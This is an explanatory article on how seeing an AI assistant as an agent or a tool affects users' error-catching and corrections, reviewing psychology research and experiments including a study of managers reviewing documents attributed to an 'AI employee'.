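# How users' mental models of AI assistants shape the quality of their corrections

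## Mental models, corrections and how both are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write letters, reports and code for people who are often the only ones to check the result before it goes out. How well they check may depend on what they think the assistant is. Suppose Ruth and Omar each run a small food bank, and each asks an assistant to turn a year's notes into a report for donors. They get the same draft, which has four faults: the meal total is wrong, the second site's opening is given the wrong month, a company that gave nothing is warmly thanked, and the appeal for renewed donations comes on the last page. Ruth thinks of the draft as something her assistant wrote, while Omar thinks of it as something he made with a tool.

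Either of them might do better. Ruth may check the draft as closely as she would a new employee's work, because other people's mistakes are easier to see than one's own. Or she may relax because someone else did the job and can answer for it. Omar may feel that every mistake is his and check the figures twice, or he may feel that he has already done the work and see no reason to repeat it. They may also correct mistakes differently, with Ruth explaining to the assistant what went wrong and Omar just typing in the right month. Finding out what happens requires measurement, which means first defining the user's mental model and the correction that results from it.

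### What a mental model is

Psychologists call a working idea of this kind a mental model. The notion goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people reason with a "small-scale model" of reality. They translate an outside process into symbols, reason from those symbols to others, and translate the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer, for example, can work out in thought whether a bridge will bear a train, without building the bridge and sending a train over it. The model need not look like the process it represents. Kelvin's tide predictor is a machine of pulleys and levers, but its parts combine their movements as the tides do.

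Craik also pointed out that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it has properties that the real thing lacks or is missing some that the real thing has. A user who models an assistant on a human colleague can make many good predictions without extra effort, for example that it will understand a request in ordinary words. But the user may also wrongly expect the assistant to remember next week what it was told today.

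Philip Johnson-Laird's 1983 book *Mental Models* gave models a larger role in reasoning. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik had thought that people reason with verbal rules. Johnson-Laird's theory, which began independently as an account of how people understand what they hear and read, holds that they reason with the models themselves, each of which represents one possibility. The introduction *What are mental models?* explains that the more possibilities a problem requires people to consider, the longer they take and the more errors they make, especially by overlooking a possibility. For example, Ruth's draft states the number of volunteers without hedging. The figure may come from her notes, or the system may have made it up. If her model of the assistant includes only the first possibility, she has no reason to check the figure.

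Donald Norman applied the idea to machines. His 1983 *Some Observations on Mental Models* describes people solving arithmetic problems on calculators while thinking aloud. Though reasonably experienced, they pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on calculators that didn't need clearing. Some deliberately pressed ENTER twice and called it a superstition. One woman wrote partial results on paper because she was afraid of wiping the memory. Norman concluded that people's models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that their ability to "run" the models in their heads is very limited. He also found that people will do extra physical work to avoid thinking. This makes some sense, since "always press CLEAR a few times" is one rule that works on every calculator. For Norman, a mental model must let its owner predict what the system will do, but it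 need not be technically accurate.

A mental model of an AI assistant is a person's working idea of what the system is, what it can do and how it will behave.

### Agent or tool, functional or structural

People's mental models of the same assistant can differ in what kind of thing they take the assistant to be. Someone with an agent frame sees it as someone who acts, knows things and can be responsible, such as a colleague or an employee. Someone with a tool frame sees it as an instrument and its output as the user's own work. Ruth has an agent frame and Omar a tool frame.

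Users' models can also differ in how much they contain. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes a functional model, which is knowing how to use a system, from a structural model, which includes a detailed understanding of how and why it works. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers typed text once someone presses "save". That belief is enough to predict that switching off without saving will lose the work, but it doesn't help when the computer will not start. With an AI assistant, functional knowledge would include knowing that one can attach a file and ask for a revision, while structural knowledge would include knowing that a language model produces text by predicting likely continuations and can therefore write a fluent sentence that no source supports.

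An older National Academies report, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, reserves the term "mental model" for knowledge of how a system works. It classes command sequences that people learn by rote, or keep on notes stuck to the screen, as a simpler kind of knowledge. By that standard, many functional models would hardly count as mental models. A broader definition is more useful for AI assistants, because people who don't know how an assistant works still have expectations about what it will do, and act on them.

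People's views of what an AI system is can vary separately from how much they know about how it works. A programmer who could explain in detail how a language model generates text may still talk about it as a teammate, while someone without that knowledge may regard it as a better typewriter. We can therefore learn little about the effects of one from an experiment on the other. For example, in *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) gave people functional or structural descriptions of a writing assistant before they wrote a cover letter, which varies their knowledge of the assistant but not what they take it to be.

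Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Norman separated the user's model of a system from the scientist's conception of that model, and every score in an experiment belongs to the scientist's side. Kulesza and colleagues worked in 2012 with a music recommender that users could adjust. They asked six multiple-choice questions, such as which of four actions would make a station play more artists like the Beatles. A right answer counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and they multiplied this by a confidence value from 1 to 4, based on how many of the options the person could rule out:

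score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

The score lies between −24 and +24. Someone with five right answers at confidence 3 and one wrong answer at confidence 4 scores 15 − 4 = 11. A confident mistake lowers the score more than a wrong guess does, which seems right, since people act on what they are sure of. In 2013 the same group instead counted the correct statements people made about a recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

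Scores like these measure knowledge, but not whether the person sees the system as an agent or a tool. To study this frame, a researcher can ask people to describe the system, introduce it to them under different labels, or watch for behaviour that people normally reserve for other people.

### Why people treat software as an agent

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) gave a reason why the agent frame need not be a mistake about computers. He considered how a player might predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, the player would trace the machine's electrical state, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program and assume that it runs as designed, but the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for this, even for their own designers. That leaves the intentional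 stance, in which the player ascribes information and goals to the computer and works out the most rational move given them. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can treat the computer as an opponent during a game, as a design when improving the program, and as a physical object when it breaks.

A user who takes the intentional stance assumes less than one who sees the assistant as an agent. Dennett stated that one can adopt the stance without any view on whether the computer is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. Ruth goes further if she holds the assistant answerable for the wrong month, because she is then sharing responsibility with the system as well as predicting what it will do. It is this sharing of responsibility that might change how carefully she reads.

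The stance also suggests how an agent frame might affect a correction. When an assistant makes an error, the user's prediction has failed. Dennett observed that when we fail to predict another person, we first suppose that they lacked some information or weighed their goals differently, and only later doubt their rationality. If Ruth carries this habit over, she will tell the assistant the right month and assume that the other dates are correct. Someone who takes the design stance could read the same error as a sign that the system handles dates badly, and check them all. Dennett did not test this on anyone, and applying it to chatbots is an extrapolation from chess computers.

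On another account, the agent frame is less of a choice. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" theory. It concerns automatic behaviour, whereas anthropomorphism is the belief that something non-human has human traits such as intentions or feelings. A person could sincerely call a computer a tool and still be polite to it.

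The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. In 1994 a computer tutored people, tested them and then praised its own performance as a tutor. People who rated the computer on that same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. Each group had only about ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new to them.

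That replication is much larger than the original and deserves more weight, at least for desktop computers. Heyselaar acknowledges, however, that people today may assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite in both rooms. The two averages of 5.7 fit that explanation because they are close to the polite group's score from 1994, but a comparison across thirty years and different populations is weak evidence. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the effect should still apply to chatbots, because the technology is new and gives far richer social cues than a desktop computer. This is an expectation rather than a result. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, the effect should weaken in people who have used chatbots every day for years.

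### From a fault to a repair

A correction is anything a user does to fix an output or the system's later behaviour, whether an edit, a rejection, a rating or a message. Unlike a prompt, it comes after the system has acted. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as a rating or a written complaint, from implicit feedback, which a developer infers from clicks, skips and time spent on a page.

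To get an assistant to fix a fault, a user must notice it, decide not to rely on the output as it stands, and put the correction into words. The system must then apply the correction. Rismani and colleagues describe human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act calls for, in similar terms, as the ability to notice, question and intervene. Even when the user does all of this well, the correction fails if the next version repeats the fault. Omar, who retypes the wrong month himself, fixes the report without having to word a correction or rely on the system to apply it, but the assistant may go on making the same mistake.

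Each of these steps has its own measures, and a frame could help at one step while it does harm at another.

### Noticing: precision, recall and F1

To measure noticing, a researcher needs a document whose errors are known, usually because the researcher put them there. Suppose the donor report contains 10 errors and a reviewer flags 5 passages, 4 of them rightly. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flagged:

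precision = 4 / 5 = 0.8

recall = 4 / 10 = 0.4

This reviewer is usually right when raising an objection, and misses more than half of what is wrong. The F1 score combines the two figures by their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. This prevents a reviewer from scoring well by flagging everything. If 10 of a report's 200 passages should be flagged, a reviewer who flags all 200 has a recall of 1.0 but a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those numbers is 0.53, while F1 is about 0.10. Simple accuracy would mislead in the opposite way, because a reviewer who flags nothing would be right about 190 of the 200 passages.

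Precision and recall together can help to show why someone catches fewer errors. In a longer report with 20 errors, a careful reviewer might flag 10 passages and be right about 8. If the same reviewer becomes reluctant to object and voices only a random half of these suspicions, they will raise 5 flags, of which 4 are right on average. Recall falls from 40% to 20%, while precision stays at 80%. If they voice only the suspicions they are surest of, precision may rise. A reviewer who reads less attentively may miss real errors and also flag correct sentences because they misread them or forgot the previous page, which can lower both recall and precision.

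| Reviewer | Flags | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Reluctant, voices half at random | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Reluctant, voices only the surest | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Less attentive | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The less attentive reviewer and the one who voices a random half of what they notice have almost the same F1 for different reasons, which matters for Ruth. If an agent frame only makes people hold back, out of politeness or because they regard the work as someone else's, it should lower their recall but not their precision. A drop in both would point to poorer reading. A drop in recall alone is weaker evidence of holding back, because a reviewer who skips whole pages and judges the rest carefully would show the same pattern. With only 5 flags per person, a single flag moves precision by 0.2,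 so the comparison needs many reviewers.

### Relying: two ways to be wrong

Having read an output, the user accepts it or does not. Since the output is itself right or wrong, there are four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. A user can easily score well on a measure that covers only one of them. For example, a user who rejects every output never over-relies but also gets no use out of the assistant.

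The choice of denominator also matters. Rismani and colleagues use the share of accepted suggestions that contain errors. If an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 20 of them flawed, one user might accept 50, including 10 flawed ones, and another might accept 90, including 18 flawed ones. Both users score 20 percent on this measure, although the first accepted 50 percent of the flawed suggestions and the second accepted 90 percent. Both measures are legitimate. The one Rismani and colleagues use describes the text that the user ends up with. How well the user resists bad suggestions is better described by the share of flawed suggestions accepted.

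The table fits short suggestions better than a four-page report, which may be mostly sound. For a report, a researcher has to apply the table to each claim or decide how many errors make the whole draft "wrong". Users may also accept text after noticing a problem with it. Omar may see that a paragraph is clumsy, decide that donors will not care, and leave it in.

### Wording: four dimensions of feedback quality

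Sharma and colleagues, who interviewed 16 users about their exchanges with chatbots, took four dimensions of good feedback from research in education and psychology. Feedback should be goal-referenced (tied to what the work is supposed to achieve), actionable (specific about what to change and how), articulated (clearly put) and progressive (building on earlier rounds instead of giving a single verdict).

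One of the weak corrections from the interviews was "Improve the flow", which Ruth could well send about her donor report. It doesn't specify a goal, a passage or a change, it leaves "flow" undefined, and it could be sent at any point in any conversation. The system has to guess what she wants, and may polish every sentence but leave the appeal for donations on the last page.

Ruth could write instead: "This report should persuade donors to renew by March, and the appeal is on the last page. Move it up to follow the first paragraph, and cut the history of the building to two sentences. Keep the shorter sentences from your last version." The first sentence states the goal and how the draft falls short of it. The instructions that follow are hard to misread, and a stranger could carry them out. Ruth can also check afterwards whether they were followed. The last sentence refers to the previous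 round, so the next draft is less likely to lose an improvement already made.

These dimensions are more subjective than precision and recall, because somebody has to judge each message. They also come from studies of teachers and learners, and a good correction of a machine need not satisfy all of them. For example, "The second site opened in June, not July" doesn't mention a goal or build on anything, but it is all the assistant needs. The dimensions matter most when the problem is with purpose, emphasis or structure, because correcting a single fact won't fix it.

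### Uptake

Whether the system takes up a correction is the simplest step to describe. A researcher compares the next version with the request and counts the requested changes that the system made. This count doesn't show whether the assistant also changed passages that the user wanted to keep, or whether it may make the same error in the next document. Sharma and colleagues heard complaints about unwanted changes and about assistants that apologised and then repeated the same answer.

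Errors can go uncorrected at each step of a review, and these losses add up. In the report with 10 errors, the reviewer correctly flags 4. Suppose the reviewer dismisses one of these as harmless and writes to the assistant about the other 3, and the assistant repairs 2, leaving 8 errors in the report. The reviewer also flagged one passage that was correct, and if the assistant introduces an error by "correcting" it, the final report has 9.

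## What leads people to see an assistant as an agent or a tool

Ruth and Omar use the same assistant, so the product alone can't explain why she sees it as a colleague and he sees it as a tool. Ruth may have chosen it because the maker advertised an "AI teammate", or because a friend talks about hers as if it were a coworker. Omar may have used spreadsheets and search engines for twenty years and expect the assistant to work like them. Either may also have changed their mind after a few weeks of use.

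### What people compare AI to

Most people have some idea of AI before they open a particular product. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. No comparison dominated. Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10 percent of the answers, brains another 10 percent, search engines 9 percent, assistants or employees 8 percent, friends 2 percent and thieves 0.5 percent.

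Some of these comparisons are hard to classify as agent or tool. A brain thinks, but one person described AI as an "external brain" to draw on when solving problems, which sounds more like an instrument. Cheng and colleagues therefore also scored each answer for human-likeness, with a method called AnthroScore. A language model estimates how likely a human pronoun is to take the place of "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it":

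score = log (probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

A score above zero counts as human-like. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher".

Human-like answers became 34 percent more common over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants increased, while those with computers and search engines declined. The answers also became warmer, but the competence they implied fell by 8 percent. Women, older people and people of colour gave more human-like answers than others did. Demographics and frequency of AI use explained 12 percent of the variation in people's trust in AI, and adding the comparisons and their scores raised this to 21 percent.

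These figures show that the public was coming to see AI as more human-like, but they reveal less about individual users. The researchers asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", and someone who answered "a calculator" might still treat their own assistant like an employee. Different people also answered each month, so the survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind, or why.

### What a label can change

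Designers can supply the comparison themselves through a product's name, description, voice and manner of speaking. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of descriptions with a travel-booking chatbot that five customer-service workers secretly operated. The workers used a fixed list of flights and hotels and did not know which description each participant had read. Some participants read that the bot was a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others read that it was a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and a control group read no description.

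Before the chat, people who had read a low-competence label expected a usability of 2.41 on a five-point scale, and those who had read a high-competence label expected 3.10. Afterward, people rated the assistants labeled as toddlers or teenagers higher (4.02) than those labeled as professionals or executives (3.58), although the same workers had played all of them. Khadpe and colleagues explain this reversal as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected, so an assistant labeled as a toddler pleasantly surprises them when it can book a flight.

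However, modest labels make people less interested in trying the bot. When 80 other people only read the descriptions, their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the high-competence labels and 1.50 for the low-competence ones. A company that wants customers therefore has a reason to describe its bot as a skilled professional, even if those customers will be harder to please.

The effect on behaviour was smaller. People wrote more to bots with a warm label, an average of 101 words compared with 82, but the kinds of words they used did not differ measurably between labels. One of the four statements used for the usability score was about spending too much time correcting the system, but the researchers did not count corrections.

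Every label in this experiment named a kind of person. A toddler and a travel executive differ in skill and warmth, but both are agents. The results show that a label can change how capable people expect an assistant to be, but leave open whether it can make them see the assistant as an agent rather than a tool.

### Other users, earlier technology and experience

People also learn about assistants from one another, and what they learn may be wrong. *Evaluating What Others Say* (Do, Brachman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a system that turns a sentence such as "when there's a new incident, send a message on Slack" into a small automated workflow. Of the 39 participants, 26 read three comments by earlier users about how the system worked, some correct and some not. Eighteen of the 26 misjudged the accuracy of at least one comment, but reading more incorrect comments had no significant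 effect on how well people understood the system. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

Testing the comments helped. Fifteen of the 26 participants could type their own sentences to check whether a comment was true, and their average understanding rose from 4.51 to 4.99 on a seven-point scale. Among the 11 who only read and judged the comments, it fell from 4.83 to 4.66.

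Do and colleagues measured what people knew about the system, not whether they saw it as an agent. The difference may matter because users could check the claims in the experiment, such as whether a sentence must contain certain exact keywords. Ruth can test a friend's claim that the assistant can read attachments, but no test would show that the friend is wrong to call it "a member of the team". Talk among users might therefore have a more lasting influence on whether they see an assistant as an agent or a tool than on what they know about it, but this experiment did not test that.

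People also form expectations of an assistant from their experience with older technology. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction with an Adaptive Dialog Agent*, asked 63 people about chatbots before they used one to look up rules on business travel. One person said they would phrase a question "much like asking a real person", while another said they would treat the chatbot "like a search engine". The survey question had mentioned both comparisons, though, so the answers don't show that people would have thought of them unprompted.

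Each participant then used one of three chatbots. One gave a single answer to each question, one led everybody through a fixed series of questions, and one adapted the number of questions to the user's wording. Participants rated eight statements about what a chatbot can understand and how it answers, both before and after using theirs. Among users of the single-answer chatbot, belief that a chatbot can help clarify a vague question fell by 2.35 points on a five-point scale. Users of the adaptive chatbot changed their ratings of only two statements, both for the better. They became less convinced that they had to ask very precise questions and more convinced that they could get a personal answer.

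The fixed series of questions did not significantly change anyone's beliefs, although it led to the right answer in only 44 percent of conversations, compared with 77 percent for the adaptive chatbot. Vanderlyn and colleagues suspect that it only confirmed low expectations. If so, a bad experience changes a user's mental model only when the user had expected something better. The size of all these changes is uncertain because the first survey asked about chatbots in general and the second asked about the one the person had just used. Someone who found this chatbot useless with vague questions could give a lower rating in the second survey without thinking any worse of other chatbots.

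The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Kim and Lim (2019) that comes closer to the agent and tool frames. People who taught new behaviour to a simulated personal assistant viewed it in either technical or social terms, and their view greatly influenced what they tried to teach it and how.

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that opinions also kept changing over several weeks of use. In its experiment, 17 teams of students each had an AI teammate, Alex Ivy, which joined their weekly chat without waiting to be asked a question. In some teams it challenged quick agreement, and in others it encouraged quiet members to speak. Students rated it more helpful in sessions where it contributed more, and how much they had trusted AI beforehand made no measurable difference. People seem to revise their view of how useful an assistant is quite readily, but they may not be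 changing their view of whether it is an agent or a tool.

### When the label does not take hold

In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) tried to influence whether people saw an AI system as a tool or a teammate by describing it as one or the other. About 150 people read about a working day in recruiting or research and imagined doing the job with the AI. They then rated it on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average was 27.67 for those given the tool description and 30.60 for those given the teammate description, a difference that could easily be chance. Separate questionnaires on how much participants saw the AI as a tool and as a teammate showed no significant difference either.

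The label may still have had some effect. With a standard error of about 4 points, the data are compatible with a teammate label raising the rating by as much as 11 points. Even then, the average would be below 40, well on the tool side of the scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Their two descriptions may have been too similar, and reading about a day's work is not the same as doing it. People may also hold firm convictions, for instance that AI can never be a real teammate, which a short text won't change. This last reason could explain why labels worked for the travel bot. People who have never used a bot can't know how good it is, so they may rely on a label like "toddler" or "trained professional", but most people already have an opinion on whether software can be a colleague. Staff may therefore still think of an AI agent as software even if their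 employer puts it on the organisation chart.

By contrast, every student team had an assistant labelled a "teammate" with a human name, and only its behaviour differed. Students with the encouraging version used more words about teammates and peers when they talked about the sessions afterwards. But they rated it less helpful than the other students rated the challenging version, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

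Nixon and colleagues warn against concluding from the word counts that these students saw the AI as more of an agent but a worse one, because nobody has validated word frequency as a measure of how people regard an AI system. The count could mislead because even "It never felt like a teammate" contains the word "teammate". An agent that keeps inviting quiet members to speak also gives students more reason to mention their peers. Although Alex Ivy had a human name and a place in the team, students used fewer expressions of agreement and less social language when replying to it than when replying to each other, whichever version they had.

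### Telling labels, beliefs and behaviour apart

People's stated preferences for AI can also differ from how they respond to it in use. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles. A third could press a button for help, a third received help automatically after a pause whose length they had set, and a third had no help. The researchers concluded that many users regarded the AI as an instrument and not as a partner. However, they asked only the 22 people without AI help whether AI should act as a coach, a teammate or a tool. Seventeen preferred a tool, one of them to avoid the "distraction of being a teammate". On a seven-point scale, people rated their teamwork with the AI at an average of 4.1 if they had the button and 4.8 if help came automatically. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint, so they give little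 reason to think that users rejected the AI as a partner.

The label a researcher assigns, the belief a person states and the way the person behaves are three different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people for metaphors instead of asking directly for their views, partly because people can treat computers socially without realising it. Behaviour can reveal views that people don't know they hold, but it is ambiguous. Someone who greets a robot before giving it a task may think of it as a colleague, or may just be saying hello out of habit.

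These distinctions affect how to read an experiment on labels. Suppose that people who see the assistant as an agent miss 10 more errors in every 100 than people who see it as a tool. Suppose also that the word "teammate" moves only 20 of every 100 readers from a tool frame to an agent frame. If the word has no other effect, the comparison between labels will show

effect of the label = share of people whose frame changes × effect of the frame = 0.2 × 10 = 2 more missed errors in every 100

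A small experiment would probably fail to detect this, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that frames don't matter. The researcher could also make the opposite mistake, because a label could have a large effect without changing the frame. Ruth might read a "teammate's" draft less carefully because the word suggests somebody has already checked it, even if she still thinks of the assistant as software.

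A researcher could instead compare people who already see an assistant as an agent with those who see it as a tool, but these groups differ in other ways. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, people who saw the AI more as a teammate also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.60). If such people overlooked more errors, the cause could be how they see the AI, how much they trust it, or something that influences both. The most informative experiments therefore assign a label at random, check whether it changed how people see the assistant, and record what they do.

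A single check may not be enough, because one person can hold both views or move between them. Scores on the tool and teammate questionnaires had a correlation of only −0.21, and it should have been more strongly negative if seeing AI as a tool ruled out seeing it as a teammate. The correlation may be weak partly because nearly everyone agreed that the AI was a tool, so those scores varied little. But Hoffmann and colleagues also consider it possible that people use AI as a tool while regarding it as a teammate.

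One of the puzzle solvers, for example, liked being able to control how many moves the AI made, suspected it of choosing wrong moves "on purpose", and wished that it would "have a mind of itself" and step in when needed. The AI was a simple search program that always took a shortest route to the solution. One person's remarks are weak evidence, but they fit Dennett's point that people choose a stance to suit their purpose. Ruth, too, might instruct the assistant as she would a machine, and start thinking of it as a careless colleague only when it gets the month wrong. A questionnaire at the start of the session would then not record how she sees the assistant when she writes her correction.

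## Catching errors when the AI is called an employee, a teammate or a tool

Some companies now list AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, alongside staff on their organisation charts. An executive at a logistics company described one such agent as "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how such a label affects the people who check the agent's work. They counted how many errors people caught, which the experiments with the travel bot and the imagined working day did not do.

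One paper begins with a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation chart or a workflow chart. The paper illustrates the practice with a fictional AI accounts clerk called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts a memo on any discrepancy and schedules routine payments, but can't release money until a human manager signs off. The manager mostly reviews work that the agent has already done, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how carefully the manager reads it.

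### Identical documents, three authors

The experiment ran in January 2026, and 813 of the managers completed it and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budgets. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but managers were randomly assigned to read in the introduction that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or a human employee called Alex who reported to them.

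On average, the label made almost no difference to how well managers reviewed the work. Managers who saw the tool label had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.48. The AI employee label lowered this by an estimated 0.003, with a standard error of 0.019, so an average fall of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. Requests for a second review hardly changed either. Managers missed more than half of the errors whichever label they saw.

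The result was different for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts. For these managers, the table shows the average for the group whose AI was called a tool. The figures for the other two groups are estimates, calculated by adding each label's effect to that average.

| Managers in organisations with AI agents on charts | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
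|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | about 0% |
| Accountability assigned to their team | 21% | 24% | 28% |

In these organisations, the AI employee label lowered F1 by 0.069, or 16 percent. If the documents contained 100 errors, managers would catch about 37 with the tool label and 30 with the AI employee label. In the other organisations F1 rose by 0.015, which could easily be chance. The two results nearly cancel out across the sample, because about 23 percent of managers belong to the first group:

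0.23 × (−0.069) + 0.77 × 0.015 ≈ −0.004

Precision fell along with recall, which suggests inattentive reading more than a reluctance to report errors that managers had noticed. The evidence for this is weaker than for the fall in F1, because the effect on precision did not differ significantly between organisations with and without AI agents on their org charts.

Managers outside these organisations reviewed drafts attributed to an "AI employee" no worse than those attributed to a tool, even though most of them had noticed the label. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, about 89 percent of those given the AI employee label answered correctly, compared with about 98 percent in organisations that listed AI agents.

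Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label matters only where it is credible. A manager may take "AI employee" as empty talk if the company has never given an AI agent a job title, but if it has, the label matches something the manager has already seen at work. A lack of credibility could also explain why the teammate description had so little effect in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues.

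The authorship check shows that managers remembered the label, but not that they had come to see the AI as an agent. The experiment's closest measure of that was the question about accountability.

### Who answers for the mistakes

After the review, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders. In organisations that include AI agents on their organisation charts, managers for whom the AI was labelled an employee gave themselves about 9 points fewer than those for whom it was labelled a tool, and gave the AI about 8 points more.

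Wiles and colleagues think this shift may explain the poorer reviews. Earlier research found that people examine information more carefully when they expect others to judge their decisions. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool is approving their own work and expects to answer for any mistakes. If an employee drafted it, the manager may feel that the mistakes belong to the employee. The manager still has the formal right to approve the budget, but leaves more of the real decision to the employee.

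In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles gives the example of a spreadsheet. Someone who makes an error in one thinks "I made a mistake", but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that Steve had made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports an interview with a manager whose organisation had named its agent Kevin. The manager said that people there respond to errors by asking "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

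A company cannot dismiss an AI employee or withhold its bonus. Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge", in which people assign responsibility to the AI although only humans can bear the consequences. One manager they interviewed recognised that the company would not give the AI a poor performance review, but still said of a mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

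Managers asked for a second review more often with ALEX-3 than with a tool, which gives this account some support. If they had read less carefully because they trusted ALEX-3 more, they should have seen less need for another reviewer. Wiles told HCAMag that managers don't necessarily think the agent's work is good, but feel that checking it is "already not my job".

The evidence from the human employee label is mixed. In organisations that list AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who thought a human had written the documents held themselves about 6 points more accountable than those given the tool label, and caught slightly more errors. That fits the link between accountability and careful reading, but not the idea that managers hand responsibility to any employee who drafts a document for them. However, these managers had no AI to share the blame with, which may have raised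 their own share. In the other organisations, the human label lowered managers' own share of accountability by about 6 points, while recall fell by less than 2 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

Results from smaller firms fit the account less well. In firms below the paper's cut-off of 1,000 employees, whether or not they listed AI agents on charts, the AI employee label shifted about 6 points of accountability from the manager to the AI. The managers' F1, which measures the quality of their review, did not fall, though the comparison is noisy.

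Supervising a person may also feel different from supervising an AI. Managers know what supervising a person involves, including checking a new colleague's work, and they can train the person or complain about them. With an AI employee, a manager may feel neither that they wrote the draft nor that they have someone to supervise. Wiles and colleagues similarly argue that managers treat AI employees as neither tools nor human workers.

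The experiment can't show whether managers missed more errors because the AI employee label made them feel less accountable, since it varied only the label. Managers also answered the accountability question after the review, so some who suspected they had done badly may have shifted the blame to protect themselves. A more direct test would be to tell half of each group that they would personally have to explain any error they missed. If feeling less accountable is the cause, the AI employee label should lead to fewer additional missed errors in that half.

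Managers' own sense of accountability may also differ from what others expect of them. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that simply pairing an employee with AI can make that employee seem the main person responsible when an outcome is harmful or disputed. So a manager may feel that ALEX-3 should answer for a budget, while others blame the manager.

### Passing the documents on

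When escalation (asking another reviewer to settle the work) carried no penalty, nearly every manager chose it, including 98 percent of those whose AI was called a tool and whose organisations had no AI agents on their charts. Wiles and colleagues therefore asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a second review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Those who declined kept the tickets they had.

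Under these rules, managers should ask for a review if they think they probably missed most of the errors. Average recall was well below half, so asking was probably the right choice for most of them. The rise in requests from 50 to 72 percent in organisations with AI agents on their charts is therefore not necessarily a failure of oversight. Managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their actual performance better under the AI employee label, by about 17 percentage points.

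This doesn't show that they had become better judges of their own work. When most people have done badly, a group that asks for help more often will be right more often, even if its members choose at random. Suppose 90 percent of the managers caught fewer than half of the errors. If 50 percent of them escalate at random, half of their decisions will match their performance. If 72 percent do, the share is

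0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.28 ≈ 0.68

That is a rise of 18 points without any insight. The actual share of managers below the threshold may have been lower, in which case some of the improvement would need another explanation. But a second measure, which compared managers' decisions to escalate with their assessments of their own performance, showed no improvement. The label also did not measurably change how confident managers felt about signing off.

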